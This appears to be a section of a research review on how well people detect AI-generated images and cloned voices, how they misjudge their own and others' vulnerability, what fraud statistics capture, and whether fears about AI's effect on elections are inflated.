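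### Overconfidence about convincing fakes

Högemann, Betke and Thomas (2025), in *What you see is not what you get anymore*, showed 104 German-speaking adults 25 real photographs and 25 AI-generated pictures of landscapes, buildings and interiors, and asked for a confidence rating from 0 to 100 after each. Differences between images accounted for 24% of the variation in whether an answer was right, while differences between participants accounted for less than 1%. The table covers the AI-generated pictures, five from each generator.

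| Generator | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence (points) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 29.0% | 65.4 | 36.4 | .42 |
| Playground v2.5 | 68.3% | 66.7 | −1.6 | .65 |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 74.2% | 69.0 | −5.2 | .63 |
| Playground v2 | 82.7% | 71.2 | −11.5 | .69 |
| Kolors | 86.7% | 71.2 | −15.6 | .67 |

Average confidence was lower than accuracy for every generator except FLUX.1-dev. Across all five generators, accuracy averaged 68.2% and confidence 68.7, but the two nearly matched only because people were underconfident about the crude fakes and far too confident about the good ones. Researchers who had used only Kolors would have reported underconfidence, and those who had used only FLUX.1-dev would have reported extreme overconfidence.

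The confidence scale ran from "not confident at all" to "very confident", so someone who was guessing might well mark 20, even though a guess between two answers is right half the time. People who mark low numbers will therefore seem underconfident whatever they know. When participants marked anything up to 60, they were right between 53% and 60% of the time. The two video studies used a scale that starts at 50, which rules out such low ratings and makes underconfidence harder to find. Some of the conflict between these studies therefore comes from their different scales.

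The scale cannot explain the result for FLUX.1-dev, where accuracy fell as confidence rose. Among the most confident answers, the gap between confidence and accuracy was almost 80 points. Participants mentioned impossible shadows or reflections in the other generators' pictures, but with FLUX.1-dev's they more often described a vague sense that everything was too perfect. This suggests that people who looked for such errors and found none may have become surer that the picture was real. The result rests on only five pictures, which the researchers selected after generating them, so it shows how a convincing fake can affect people's confidence but not how common such fakes are.

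The same pattern was milder across Köbis and colleagues' videos. Accuracy on individual videos ranged from 47% to 78%, but average confidence ranged only from 74% to 83%. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues cite a study of deepfake faces in which participants did slightly better than chance and were also overconfident. In Ivory and colleagues' study, people were at least as confident about the voices that fooled them as about the faces that often didn't.

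The evidence for overconfidence is strongest for individual items. As fakes become more convincing, people's confidence changes much less than their accuracy, so they are too sure of their answers about the fakes most likely to deceive them. There is much weaker evidence that people overrate their overall score or that the worst detectors are the most confident. How overconfident people are in daily life depends mainly on which fakes they encounter, so laboratory studies, where researchers choose the fakes, may not reflect it.

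Experience does not clearly protect people from this error. Högemann and colleagues measured how well confidence matched accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a person's confidence (from 0 to 1) and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives .25. Participants who had used AI image tools scored .280, and those who had not scored .228, although the experienced group got slightly more images right. The difference could come partly from the measure, which favors people who keep their ratings near the middle, and the groups were small (62 and 42 people). But it fits the possibility that people who know the usual flaws of AI images gain confidence faster than accuracy.

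## Impersonation and fraud outside the laboratory

People in detection experiments know that some of the voices or faces are fake, and wrong answers have no consequences for them. A criminal using a cloned voice gives no warning. The call arrives among many genuine ones, the caller tells a story to get money quickly, and the voice may sound like the victim's daughter. Some of these differences make people safer than their test scores suggest, while others make them more vulnerable.

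### What suspicion by ear is worth

Suppose Jo catches 70% of cloned voices and wrongly suspects 30% of genuine ones, roughly as players did in the 2021 version of Müller and Choong's game. Suppose also that one in 1,000 of Jo's calls is fake. Out of 100,000 calls, Jo catches 70 of the 100 fakes but also suspects 29,970 of the 99,900 genuine calls.

share of suspected calls that really are fake = 70 ÷ (70 + 29,970) = 0.23%

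By hanging up on every suspicious caller, Jo would reject 428 genuine callers for each impostor. Even someone better at spotting fakes, who caught 95% of them and suspected only 5% of genuine calls, would be wrong about 98% of the calls they suspected.

The share of fakes, or base rate, is much higher for some kinds of call. For example, genuine calls from a crying relative who needs money within the hour are rare, so a larger share of such calls are fake. The table assumes, for illustration, that half are.

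| Calls | Share that are fake | Chance of a fake if it sounds fake | Chance of a fake if it sounds real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All calls | 0.1% | 0.23% | 0.04% |
| Urgent pleas for money | 50% | 70% | 30% |

Jo should treat ordinary calls as genuine and verify urgent pleas, whatever they sound like. An ordinary call that sounds fake is still almost certainly genuine, and an urgent plea that sounds real still has a 30% chance of being fraudulent, which is too high to send money without checking.

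Base rates of fakes also differ between telephones and social media. Hany Farid, who studies digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates that half of the content widely viewed on the internet is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*. If he is right, people have far more reason to be suspicious of popular posts than of phone calls.

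### Why trusting people are usually right

A person who believes every caller makes one mistake in 1,000 calls, while Jo makes about 300. Whether Jo's suspicion is worthwhile depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), a survey of 5,173 American adults, reported a median scam loss of $500 and an average of $5,578, which a few very large losses push up. If a successful fake call costs the median amount, Jo's policy saves money only if hanging up on a genuine caller costs less than about $1.20. If it costs the average amount, the limit is about $13. Hanging up on a doctor or an employer could easily cost more than that.

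Most people already reject nearly all the attempts they notice. In the same survey, 41% of adults said that scammers contacted them at least once a day, and 6% said they had personally lost money to a scam in 2025. That works out to at least about 2,500 attempts for every person who lost money. Many of those attempts were probably crude, so this ratio doesn't show how well people can spot a good impersonation.

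Fake calls are rare, but someone who believes every caller will believe an impostor too. Criminals also choose when to contact people. One woman told Gallup that after she posted online about two missing cats, a caller claiming to be from the sheriff's department transferred her to a supposed veterinary clinic, which said that her cat's surgery would cost more than $780. "Every question I asked, they had the perfect answer," she said. Another woman's father changed an employee's bank details after receiving an email on the day he was issuing the payroll.

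Neither story mentions AI, and neither victim was obviously gullible. A sheriff's department might well call about a lost pet, and employees do change banks. Both victims relied on expectations that are nearly always right.

A small study of fraud victims also casts doubt on the idea that people fall for fraud mainly because they are too trusting. *The Role of Cognition, Personality, and Trust in Fraud Victimization* (Judges, Gallant and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 151 people in Ontario aged 60 to 90. Victims and non-victims reported similar levels of trust in other people, although victims rated their own cognitive abilities lower. The researchers asked about trust after the fraud, so victims might have been more trusting beforehand.

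### Recognising a voice and judging whether it is real

Someone who hears a cloned voice on the phone could notice that it doesn't sound like the person they know, or that it doesn't sound human. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested these two abilities separately. They recorded 220 American speakers and cloned each voice from two short recordings, with an ElevenLabs service that costs as little as $5 a month.

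In the first experiment, 304 people heard pairs of clips with different words and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. The researchers did not mention AI. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, people answered "same person" about 80% of the time. The typical listener gave that answer for only 11% of pairs in which two different people with similar voices were speaking, so listeners were not simply answering "same person" every time.

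In the second experiment, 300 other people heard one clip at a time, knowing that some were AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, which is better than chance (d′ of about 0.7), but they still mistook about four in ten clones for real voices.

A father who says "that was my daughter's voice" after a scam call may be right about how the voice sounded, but he is wrong to conclude that his daughter was speaking. That inference used to be a good one, but voice cloning has weakened it. In the first experiment, the typical listener answered "same person" 100% of the time for two real clips of one speaker and 83% of the time for a clone. That answer was nine times as likely for the true speaker as for a similar-sounding stranger, but only 1.2 times as likely for the true speaker as for a clone. Recognising a voice therefore still helps to rule out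 a human impostor but does little to rule out a clone.

The experiments leave out several features of a real call. The listeners didn't know the speakers, and a parent might notice a phrase their child wouldn't use that a stranger would miss. But a frightened parent on a poor line, with no genuine recording for comparison, could do worse than the listeners did.

Barrington and colleagues suggest keeping a caller talking by asking open questions, because people judged longer clips more accurately in the second experiment. But in the first experiment, people answered "same person" more often for longer pairs, though the analysis combined genuine pairs with pairs that included a clone. A long conversation might expose an artificial voice or strengthen the impression that the caller is a relative.

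The content of a call can reveal a fraud even when the voice is convincing. In January 2024, tens of thousands of Democratic voters received a call in President Biden's voice telling them not to vote in New Hampshire's primary. A voter could recognise Biden's voice and still wonder why he would want his supporters to stay at home.

### Faces that look more real to older people

Older people are a particular concern because criminals often target them with fake romantic partners and financial advisers. According to the University of Florida's *Deepfake faces appear “hyperreal.” These brain scans may explain why*, published in November 2026, psychologist Natalie Ebner's team showed 80 faces, half of them AI-generated, to 126 people aged 18 to 89. Participants rated how real each face was during a brain scan. Both younger and older adults rated the AI faces as more real than the photographs,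 and the difference was larger among older adults.

The researchers focused on the anterior insula, a brain region that helps people notice important or suspicious information. It was less active when participants looked at AI faces, and lower activity was associated with higher ratings of realism. Activity did not differ significantly between the age groups, so it doesn't explain why older people showed the stronger bias. It is also unclear whether lower activity caused the higher ratings or the reverse. Ebner suggests that AI faces feel familiar because they look average.

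The study fits the earlier finding that people judged StyleGAN2's faces to be real more often than photographs of real people. It conflicts with Kim and colleagues' portrait test, where people in their sixties scored well above chance. The faces that researchers choose probably matter as much as the viewers' age. Barrington and colleagues tested voices and found no effect of listeners' age, but their listeners averaged only 35, so they had few older people.

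It also does not follow that older people lose money to scammers more often. The university describes older adults as "already more susceptible to scams", but Yang, Zhang and Yu (2024) report in *Age differences in trust and fraud* that researchers have reached no consensus on this. Gallup found in 2025 that people in different age groups were scammed at similar rates. Older people may still be easier to deceive but be scammed no more often, because scammers reach them less or because they are more careful with strangers. The survey results reflect exposure, caution and skill together, whereas Ebner's team measured only one part of skill.

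### What the official figures count

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) is the best official source on AI-related fraud. It summarises about a million complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, of which 22,364 mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. According to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), the 2025 report was the first in the series to count losses to AI-related scams.

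| Type of crime | All reported losses | Losses in AI-related complaints | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise (such as posing as a manager to order a payment) | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Technical support fraud | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and similar scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
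| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
| All complaints | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

Perhaps the best-known AI scam is the "distress" call, which uses the cloned voice of a relative in trouble. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to these calls, less than 1% of all reported AI-related losses. Most of the losses came from investment frauds, in which criminals used AI to run thousands of conversations or to fake celebrity endorsements.

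People aged 60 and over made 14% of the AI-related complaints, compared with 20% of all complaints, but suffered 39% of the AI-related losses. Their losses averaged about $112,000 per complaint, four times the average for everyone else. This may be because older victims have more savings to lose, rather than because they are easier to fool.

The count depends on whether victims realise that AI was involved. It misses those who never suspect that a voice was synthetic and includes those who wrongly blame a deepfake. The FBI reports that AI-related investment losses were far smaller than total investment losses, and infers that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. Many probably don't, but the same gap would appear if most investment frauds used no AI.

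In Gallup's survey, victims reported only 13% of scams to the FTC or federal law enforcement, and the rate rose from 3% for losses under $125 to 20% for losses of $2,000 or more. Respondents said that 12% of the scams in their households had involved AI or a deepfake. If that share also applies to the 15.1 million adults who Gallup estimates lost money, about 1.8 million people encountered such a scam in 2025, some 80 times the number of AI-related complaints to the FBI. The AI figures also depend on what victims noticed or guessed.

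Estimates of total losses vary widely. Gallup estimated that Americans lost $68 billion to all scams, more than four times the $16 billion reported to the FTC. The Consumer Federation of America estimated losses to online scams and crimes at $148.2 billion, including $6.3 billion from AI-enabled fraud, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both of the federation's figures are about seven times the FBI's, so the federation seems to have assumed that victims under-report AI fraud about as much as other online crime. If victims often fail to notice that AI was used, losses to AI-enabled fraud could be much higher.

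Other official statistics cover impersonation or deception in general, whether or not it involved AI. The FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency, reported that Americans lost $3.5 billion to impostors in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that British losses to frauds that trick people into making a payment rose 22% in the first half of 2026, to £316 million, while losses to payments made without the customer's permission fell 2%. AI may have contributed to both increases, but the totals don't show how much.

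Even a complete count of frauds involving AI would not show how many victims would have been deceived without it. The fraud figures also omit AI impersonations that failed, so nobody can calculate how often they succeed. The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), likewise concludes that such harms are well documented but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited.

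### Whether people who feel safe are at greater risk

Going by Gallup's 6% figure, a person who predicted at the start of 2025 that they would not lose money to a scam that year had about a 94% chance of being right. The same prediction is riskier over a lifetime, since 24% of adults told Gallup that they had lost money to a scam at some point in their adult life. Confidence about avoiding scams is therefore often justified. To show that it is dangerous, researchers need to find that confident people become victims more often than others.

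Evidence from Japan suggests that people might misjudge their own vulnerability to fraud. *Psychosocial characteristics of victims of special fraud among Japanese older adults* compared fraud victims' accounts of what they were like before the crime with non-victims' accounts of themselves. The victims described themselves as having been more confident that they would not be scammed, and readier to listen to strangers at the door and to pick up the phone at once. The paper cites an earlier finding that 95.2% of victims of "It's Me" fraud, in which a caller poses as a relative, had thought they would not be scammed.

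These findings all rely on people recalling, after the crime, how confident they had been before it. Someone who has lost their savings may remember feeling surer than they did, because the loss makes any earlier confidence look foolish. The 95.2% figure also needs a comparison with people who never lost money. If 95% of them would say the same, confidence is unrelated to risk.

A survey of 10,000 people by the security company F-Secure has a similar problem. Many respondents thought they could spot a scam, and two-fifths of these became victims, according to TechRadar's *‘Scams are getting so much more efficient'*. Without the share of less confident people who became victims, this figure can't show whether confidence is harmful. F-Secure also sells protection, so it has an interest in making confidence look misplaced.

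In a survey of 1,252 Americans in early 2026, many said they were confident they could detect scams, while a majority thought AI was making fraudulent messages harder to identify, according to WTOP's *Survey nearly half of Americans receive scam messages every day* (2026). Some respondents may believe they can keep up with AI scams that will fool other people, which would be another case of third-person perception. Others may think detecting scams has become harder but is still manageable.

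Many people also misjudge which age groups are at risk. The Pew Research Center surveyed 9,397 American adults in April 2025 and found that people regard older adults as more vulnerable to online scams and attacks, although many younger adults have experienced them too. One woman in her fifties told Gallup that she had "always thought it was the older people" until she lost money to a false job offer. In the same survey, 80% of people aged 60 and over called scams a major threat, compared with 51% of those under 40, yet younger adults lost money about as often. Younger adults may worry too little, although the question was about the threat to Americans in general, not to themselves.

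In the most realistic test, reported in *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, researchers posing as an invented government agency contacted older Americans about a possible breach of their retirement benefits. Of those contacted, 68.5% did not engage, 15.1% engaged but seemed wary, and 16.4% engaged without scepticism. Nearly three-quarters of this last group, about 12% of everyone tested, gave personal information. Cognition, financial literacy and awareness of scams were all related to vulnerability.

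Some of the people who did not engage may have recognised a fraud, and others may have ignored an unfamiliar contact. Both groups were safe, but a test of skill at detecting fraud would not have measured what protected the second group. The Japanese victims' habit of answering the phone at once is also a matter of exposure rather than skill. A confident person who never answers unknown numbers may be at less risk than an anxious one who answers them all.

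Researchers could test the effect of confidence directly by adding one step to this design. They would first ask people how likely they were to fall for an impersonation, then call them unannounced several weeks later, using either a human voice or a cloned one. Comparing people's forecasts with their responses would show whether confident people are easier to deceive, and comparing the two kinds of call would show how much cloning adds to the risk of being deceived.

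### Checking through another channel

A person who receives an urgent request by phone can hang up and call the supposed caller on a number they already have. This works however convincing a voice clone is, because it doesn't depend on how the voice sounds. People also need to do it only for the few calls that ask for money, passwords or secrecy.

*The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) argues that people should no longer treat a familiar voice or face as proof of identity. The case for checking identity in other ways rests more on this kind of reasoning than on experiments. LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues (2025), in *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults*, held focus groups with 37 people aged 65 and over and found that they often relied on trusted people to help them detect scams. The focus groups do not show how much money this saves.

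Checking fails if the scammer controls the second channel. Half of the scams in Gallup's survey involved two or more means of communication, so a text message that confirms a phone call may come from the same criminal. In the missing-cats case, the supposed sheriff's department transferred the woman to the supposed clinic, and the fraud was discovered only when her husband called the police separately. Generations' *Scammers steal billions from elders and others* reports that impostors often pose as a business and a government agency in the same scam. A check is therefore useful only if the person who received the request starts it.

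A reply from the sender's own account may not be enough to confirm who is writing either. A woman in her twenties sent $60 to a criminal who had taken over a friend's social media account and asked her for a loan. The friend had asked for money before, so the request didn't seem odd. A phone call would probably have exposed the fraud, but few people would think it necessary for $60.

Scammers try to keep victims from checking their stories by stopping them from talking to others, as the Japanese paper warns, and by creating urgency. An unanswered call to the relative doesn't expose the scam, because a relative in the trouble the scammer describes might be unable to answer. Relying on family for checks is also a problem when they aren't available. One young man told Gallup that his mother asks him about every text from a bank, and that he worries about what she will do when he isn't there.

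Overconfidence probably does most of its harm by discouraging people from making a second call to check who contacted them, although none of the surveys measured this. A fixed rule requiring the check avoids this problem because it applies however sure a person feels. An accountant interviewed by Gallup said that at her workplace, a colleague must phone a company to confirm its details before anyone sends a wire transfer. She still lost money to a fraudulent advertisement on social media, a type of fraud that confirming a caller's identity doesn't prevent.

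## How the public and policymakers estimate the risk

People who call AI persuasion or impersonation a danger to society are mostly estimating how it affects strangers. Voters do this when they tell pollsters they want stricter rules, and officials do so when they write the rules. If they misjudge how vulnerable strangers are, they may also misjudge the danger and choose the wrong protection.

### Worry and opinions of strangers

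Altay and Acerbi (2023), in *People believe misinformation is a threat because they assume others are gullible*, ran two surveys in the UK and two in the US, each with about 300 people. The surveys took place in early 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and asked about false news in general. The first survey in each country measured how serious a threat people considered false news to be, along with five things that might be related to that worry: dislike of new technology, beliefs that social problems have simple causes and solutions, that the world is dangerous, and that false news is hard for everyone to spot, and the difference between people's ratings of their own and others' ability to spot false news.

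The gap correlated most strongly with worry in both countries, at .28 in the UK and .30 in the US. None of the other four correlations exceeded .17. The table shows the ratings that make up the gap, on a scale from 1 to 7, where a higher rating means more confidence in the rated person's ability to spot false news.

| Whose ability | Average rating, UK | Average rating, US | Who worried more | Correlation, UK and US |
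|---|---|---|---|---|
| One's own | 5.14 | 5.13 | People who rated it high | .14, .16 |
| Friends and family | 4.18 | 4.17 | No reliable difference | .10, .07 |
| People in general | 3.47 | 3.27 | People who rated it low | .26, .30 |

A low opinion of strangers predicted worry almost as well as the whole gap did. What people think of themselves seems to matter less.

The "because" in the paper's title is a causal claim that the surveys can't establish. People who already worry about false news may conclude that strangers are falling for it, or alarming news reports may cause both the worry and the belief that others are vulnerable. All five factors together explained only about a tenth of the differences in worry. Assuming that thinking less well of others than of oneself does cause worry, a rough calculation from the published regressions suggests that closing this gap would reduce worry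 by 0.1 to 0.3 points on a scale from 1 to about 3.7.

People can also worry more about who uses a technology than about who falls for it. Altay and Acerbi cite research in which people worried most about misinformation from powerful actors such as elected politicians. In the American focus groups in *Does “distance lend enchantment”?*, the 14 museum visitors, many of them highly educated in science, focused on other people's inability to cope with deepfakes, while the 13 people recruited around a Boston shopping mall talked more about the people who make and run AI systems. Someone can be very worried about what a government might do with deepfakes without thinking voters gullible.

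In their second survey in each country, Altay and Acerbi showed people alarming headlines from prominent news outlets about misinformation. People who were more worried were more willing to share the headlines, by about half a point on a scale from 1 to 6 for each extra point of worry. Altay and Acerbi note that few people share the headlines they say they would, so the surveys are only weak evidence of how such alarm spreads.

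### From perceived influence to support for rules

*Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity* reports an experiment on how encountering automated accounts affects these judgements. The 964 participants each labelled 20 Twitter profiles, half of them bot-like, as human or bot, and were not told which answers were right. They answered the same questions before and after the task.

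| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated share of social media accounts that are bots | 31.9% | 37.8% |
| Confidence in spotting bots (1 to 7) | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| Perceived influence on self (1 to 5) | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Perceived influence on others (1 to 5) | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Share who wanted the strictest rules (656 participants) | 27.1% | 38.6% |

Participants' initial estimates of the share of bots on Twitter were high. Twitter's own figure in 2021 was 5%, and researchers had estimated 9% to 15% in 2017, though there is no agreed definition of a bot. Seeing ten bots among 20 profiles probably raised participants' estimates further.

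The gap between self and others widened by only about 0.1 points, and this change did not reliably predict who wanted stricter rules. People moved further towards strict rules if they came to think that bots influenced others more, or if they lost confidence in their own ability to spot bots. All the measured changes and the participants' backgrounds together explained only about 3% of the differences in how far people moved. The experiment had no control group, so some of the shift may come from asking people the same questions twice.

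The researchers conclude that such policy preferences are "not entirely rational", which seems too harsh on some participants. A person who expects to recognise bots easily and then struggles has learned that it is harder than they thought, and could sensibly want more help from the law. It is harder to defend using 20 hand-picked profiles to judge how common bots are.

Support for a ban may not reflect an estimate of influence. In *Perceived offensiveness to the self, not that to others*, 727 American adults rated how much pornography, beer commercials and graphic violence harmed them, harmed others, offended them and offended others. The table shows how much support for censorship, measured from 1 to 7, rose with each extra point on one rating when the other ratings stayed the same.

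| Rating | Pornography | Beer commercials | Graphic violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offence to oneself | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Harm to others | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Harm to oneself | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Offence to others | −0.04 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

Offence to oneself was by far the best predictor of support for censorship. Perceived harm to others also predicted support for all three kinds, so the result doesn't overturn the older research on the third-person effect. But it means much of the support for a ban may come from disgust or annoyance.

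The study did not cover AI. If the same pattern holds there, the public could press hardest for rules against the most offensive uses, such as deepfake pornography, and care little about the most persuasive ones if they offend hardly anyone, as with a polite chatbot that argues about taxes. A poll that finds strong support for a law against deepfakes therefore doesn't show that people think deepfakes change many minds.

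### The case that the fears are inflated

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, suggest that the third-person effect may explain why fears about AI and elections are so widespread. Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People think that AI influences others more than themselves.
2. In thinking so, they overestimate its influence on others.
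3. They base their estimate of the danger on that influence.
4. Therefore they overestimate the danger.

Surveys on deepfakes show that people rate others as more influenced than themselves. It is much less certain that they overestimate the influence on others. Douglas and Sutton's participants judged other people's attitude change about right, but people in other studies overestimated the effects of opinion polls and of messages about masks. Nobody has compared perceived with actual influence on others for AI, and Velez and colleagues' eight-week experiment suggests the answer would depend on the setting.

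Whether people are too pessimistic about others' vulnerability depends on the task. Altay and Acerbi think their participants were too pessimistic about how well strangers resist false news, because people in other studies recognised most of it and largely avoided the websites that publish it. Similar pessimism about AI-generated faces would often be justified, since people in several experiments did no better than guessing when asked to tell them from real ones.

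The evidence that people base their estimates of danger on the supposed gullibility of others is weak, as the small correlations show. Even if they did, the conclusion would not follow, because danger depends on more than how easily people give way:

harm to society = people reached × share of them influenced × damage per person influenced

If someone overestimates the share of people AI influences among those it reaches by 50%, but thinks it reaches only half as many people as it does, their estimate of the harm will be a quarter too low (1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75). People's fears may still be inflated, but finding out requires evidence of what AI has actually done.

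### The case that people are underprotected

The opposite argument is that people underestimate how easily AI can influence or deceive them, so they feel safe, take few precautions and see little need for rules. By the same reasoning, officials who feel equally safe fail to protect the public.

Douglas and Sutton's experiments and the autocomplete studies give some support to the claim that people misjudge their own vulnerability. People are also too sure of their answers about the most convincing fakes. But most people who expect not to lose money to fraud in a given year are right.

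There is little evidence that people who feel safe oppose rules. In Altay and Acerbi's study, more confident participants worried slightly more about false news. In studies of censorship, people's ratings of the harm to themselves hardly predict their support for it, so persuading them that they are vulnerable might not change their policy views much. The bot experiment is weak evidence to the contrary, since participants who lost confidence became more supportive of strict rules.

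The claim about precautions is more plausible, since people who think they can recognize a fake voice have less reason to call back and check, but nobody has measured how much this matters.

Both arguments could be partly right, because they concern different decisions. Altay and Acerbi cite a 2016 Pew survey in which 88% of Americans said fake news had caused confusion and 84% were at least somewhat confident they could recognise it. Someone who holds both views might support a law to protect people they consider gullible and still send money to a scammer who uses a cloned voice.

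### What officials, journalists and experts believe

No published study appears to have asked legislators or regulators to estimate AI's influence on both themselves and the public. The available evidence consists of public statements and a few surveys of experts. According to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*, Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the European Commission, compared deepfakes of politicians to "an atomic bomb" that could change voters' preferences. A politician who argues for rules has reason to choose a vivid comparison, so the remark is a poor measure of what she privately expected.

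Simon and Altay cite a large survey of AI researchers in which 86% were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and the spread of false information, and 79% were as concerned about the manipulation of public opinion. The figures measure concern, not how many votes or beliefs the researchers think AI will change, so nobody can check them against what happens.

Experts have made mistakes when they gave testable predictions. Most of the researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann consulted got the direction of a chatbot's effect wrong, and political practitioners did no better than the public at picking persuasive messages. Journalists and fact-checkers, who concentrated on deception, expected too narrow a range of uses for AI. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of Taiwan and India around their 2024 elections, found all the uses they had expected, but campaigns also used AI to make openly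 artificial promotional images and to flood the debate with their own version of events.

Politicians may not share the public's errors, because they have staff, hear from lobbyists, and are the people whom political deepfakes depict. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, mention a candidate for mayor in Louisiana who blamed a deepfake advertisement for helping to defeat him. A politician in that position may feel more vulnerable than the average voter, which would reverse the usual gap between how people rate their own risk and other people's. He may also find it more comfortable to blame the deepfake for his loss than his own record.

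Simon and Altay also list reasons for exaggerated fears that are unrelated to how people judge strangers. Companies and academics may benefit from making AI sound powerful, news outlets compete for attention, and politicians see an opportunity. Other people are simply worried, sometimes after a bad experience of their own.

### Official assessments and sceptics

The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, is the closest thing to an official international assessment. It concludes that AI is often at least as persuasive as non-experts in experiments, but that evidence of real-world effects remains limited. When AI companies investigated influence campaigns that had used their products, they found little sign that people had shared the material widely. Only around 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media was AI-generated.

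Bengio and colleagues suggest some reasons for the difference. Getting a message in front of people often costs more than writing it. Outside experiments, wrong beliefs also matter more, and people hear competing views. The researchers think the risk could rise sharply if people come to depend on AI systems or if companies train these systems on users' reactions, but it could also level off.

Simon and Altay agree with much of this but conclude more firmly that people have overestimated AI's influence on elections. They rely mainly on research into campaigning. A review of 40 field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on whom Americans voted for in general elections, and nine new experiments also found no average effect. Another team removed political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential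 election and found no effect on turnout or opinions of the candidates. Campaigns and their supporters still spent more than $15 billion in the 2024 American election cycle.

The main dispute is whether such findings also apply to chatbots, which can answer objections in a way that advertisements can't. However, human campaigners can answer objections too, and the field experiments that included contact with them still found an average effect of zero. Lin and colleagues' chatbots did move voters, but those voters had agreed to a conversation. The sceptics' case therefore depends heavily on how hard it is for campaigns to get anyone's attention, and it would weaken if many people began to ask chatbots how to vote.

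Both assessments also predate the experiment in which AI beat champion debaters. Bengio and colleagues used evidence published before December 2025, so their comparison of AI with non-experts now understates how persuasive AI can be in a text conversation. The later result does not show that AI persuades more people outside experiments.

### Election forecasts and what happened

Nancy Gibbs of Harvard's Shorenstein Center predicted that history would remember 2024 as the first AI election, according to Harvard Magazine's *AI and Democracy* (2023). Simon and Altay quote a more alarming forecast of a "tech-enabled Armageddon". In a published debate, Farid and McIsaac's *Will AI-Generated Misinformation Impact the Results of the 2024 Presidential Election?* (2024), the forensics expert Hany Farid wrote that AI misinformation would definitely affect the election, but that nobody knew how much.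 Because his forecast didn't specify the size of the effect, no result could have refuted it.

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, found no significant evidence that AI altered election results in 2024, according to Tech Policy Press. *Researchers Find Some Worry, Some Hope for AI in Democracy* (2024) describes an analysis by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, who study technology and public policy at Harvard and concluded that the feared "death of truth" had not happened and that AI had mattered more as a tool for mass communication.

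Forecasters were more accurate about how much AI content there would be. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite an estimate that about 12% of the images in ordinary users' posts on X about the 2024 presidential election were AI-generated. In *Don’t Let Generative AI Distract Us from the Real Election Risks*, Motyl and Gurley report that 47% of American voters said they sometimes saw election content they thought was AI-generated. They add that many of the images and clips with the most impact that year showed real events.

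Finding no evidence that deepfakes changed an election result is weaker than finding that they had no effect. A deepfake that lowered a candidate's vote share by half a percentage point would change the result only in a very close race, and nobody would notice the effect in other races. Just Security's *Don’t Downplay Risks of AI for Democracy*, written in mid-2024, warned against "a false sense of security" for a similar reason.

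The warnings returned before the American midterm elections of November 2026. The Fulcrum published *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) a month before the vote. Two weeks later, Solender (2026), in *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true*, described a wave of AI attack advertisements. Walker (2026), in *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads*, reported that campaigns and their allies had by then spent more than $137 million on AI-generated advertisements, most of it on the Republican side. That is about 1% of the cost of the entire 2024 election cycle.

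After the vote, Javaid (2026) reported in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that the ads had not swayed voters. James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the most deepfaked candidates, won the Senate race in Texas, and Republicans lost heavily up and down the ballot.

These results fit the sceptics' view but don't test it well. Most AI advertisements came from a party having a bad year, which might have lost by more without them. Talarico won despite the deepfakes, but they may still have reduced his vote. A proper test would show the advertisements to randomly chosen voters and compare those voters with others who had not seen the advertisements.

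The 2026 campaign also showed that a fake can reach the public even if no voter is especially gullible. Abdiaziz Ahmed (2026) describes in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* how Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and tried to place almost 100 false stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. Legitimate outlets published some of them before OpenAI stopped the operation. Readers had good reason to trust those outlets, and the editors made the mistake. It is unknown how many readers changed their minds as a result.

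### The price of too much alarm

Exaggerated fear of fakes helps people deny real evidence. A politician caught on camera can claim that AI generated the video. Researchers call this advantage the liar's dividend, and it grows as the public comes to believe that convincing fakes are everywhere. The Atlantic Council (2024), an American think tank, describes a viral claim from the 2024 US presidential campaign that photographs of a crowd at a Kamala Harris rally must be fake because the crowd did not appear in the reflection on her plane. The crowd was real, but the plane was at the wrong angle to reflect it.

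That claim was easy to refute because thousands of people had been there and journalists had taken their own photographs. Someone who dismisses a real recording of a private conversation as fake faces no such witnesses, so the liar's dividend is probably larger there. One case doesn't show how often such denials succeed.

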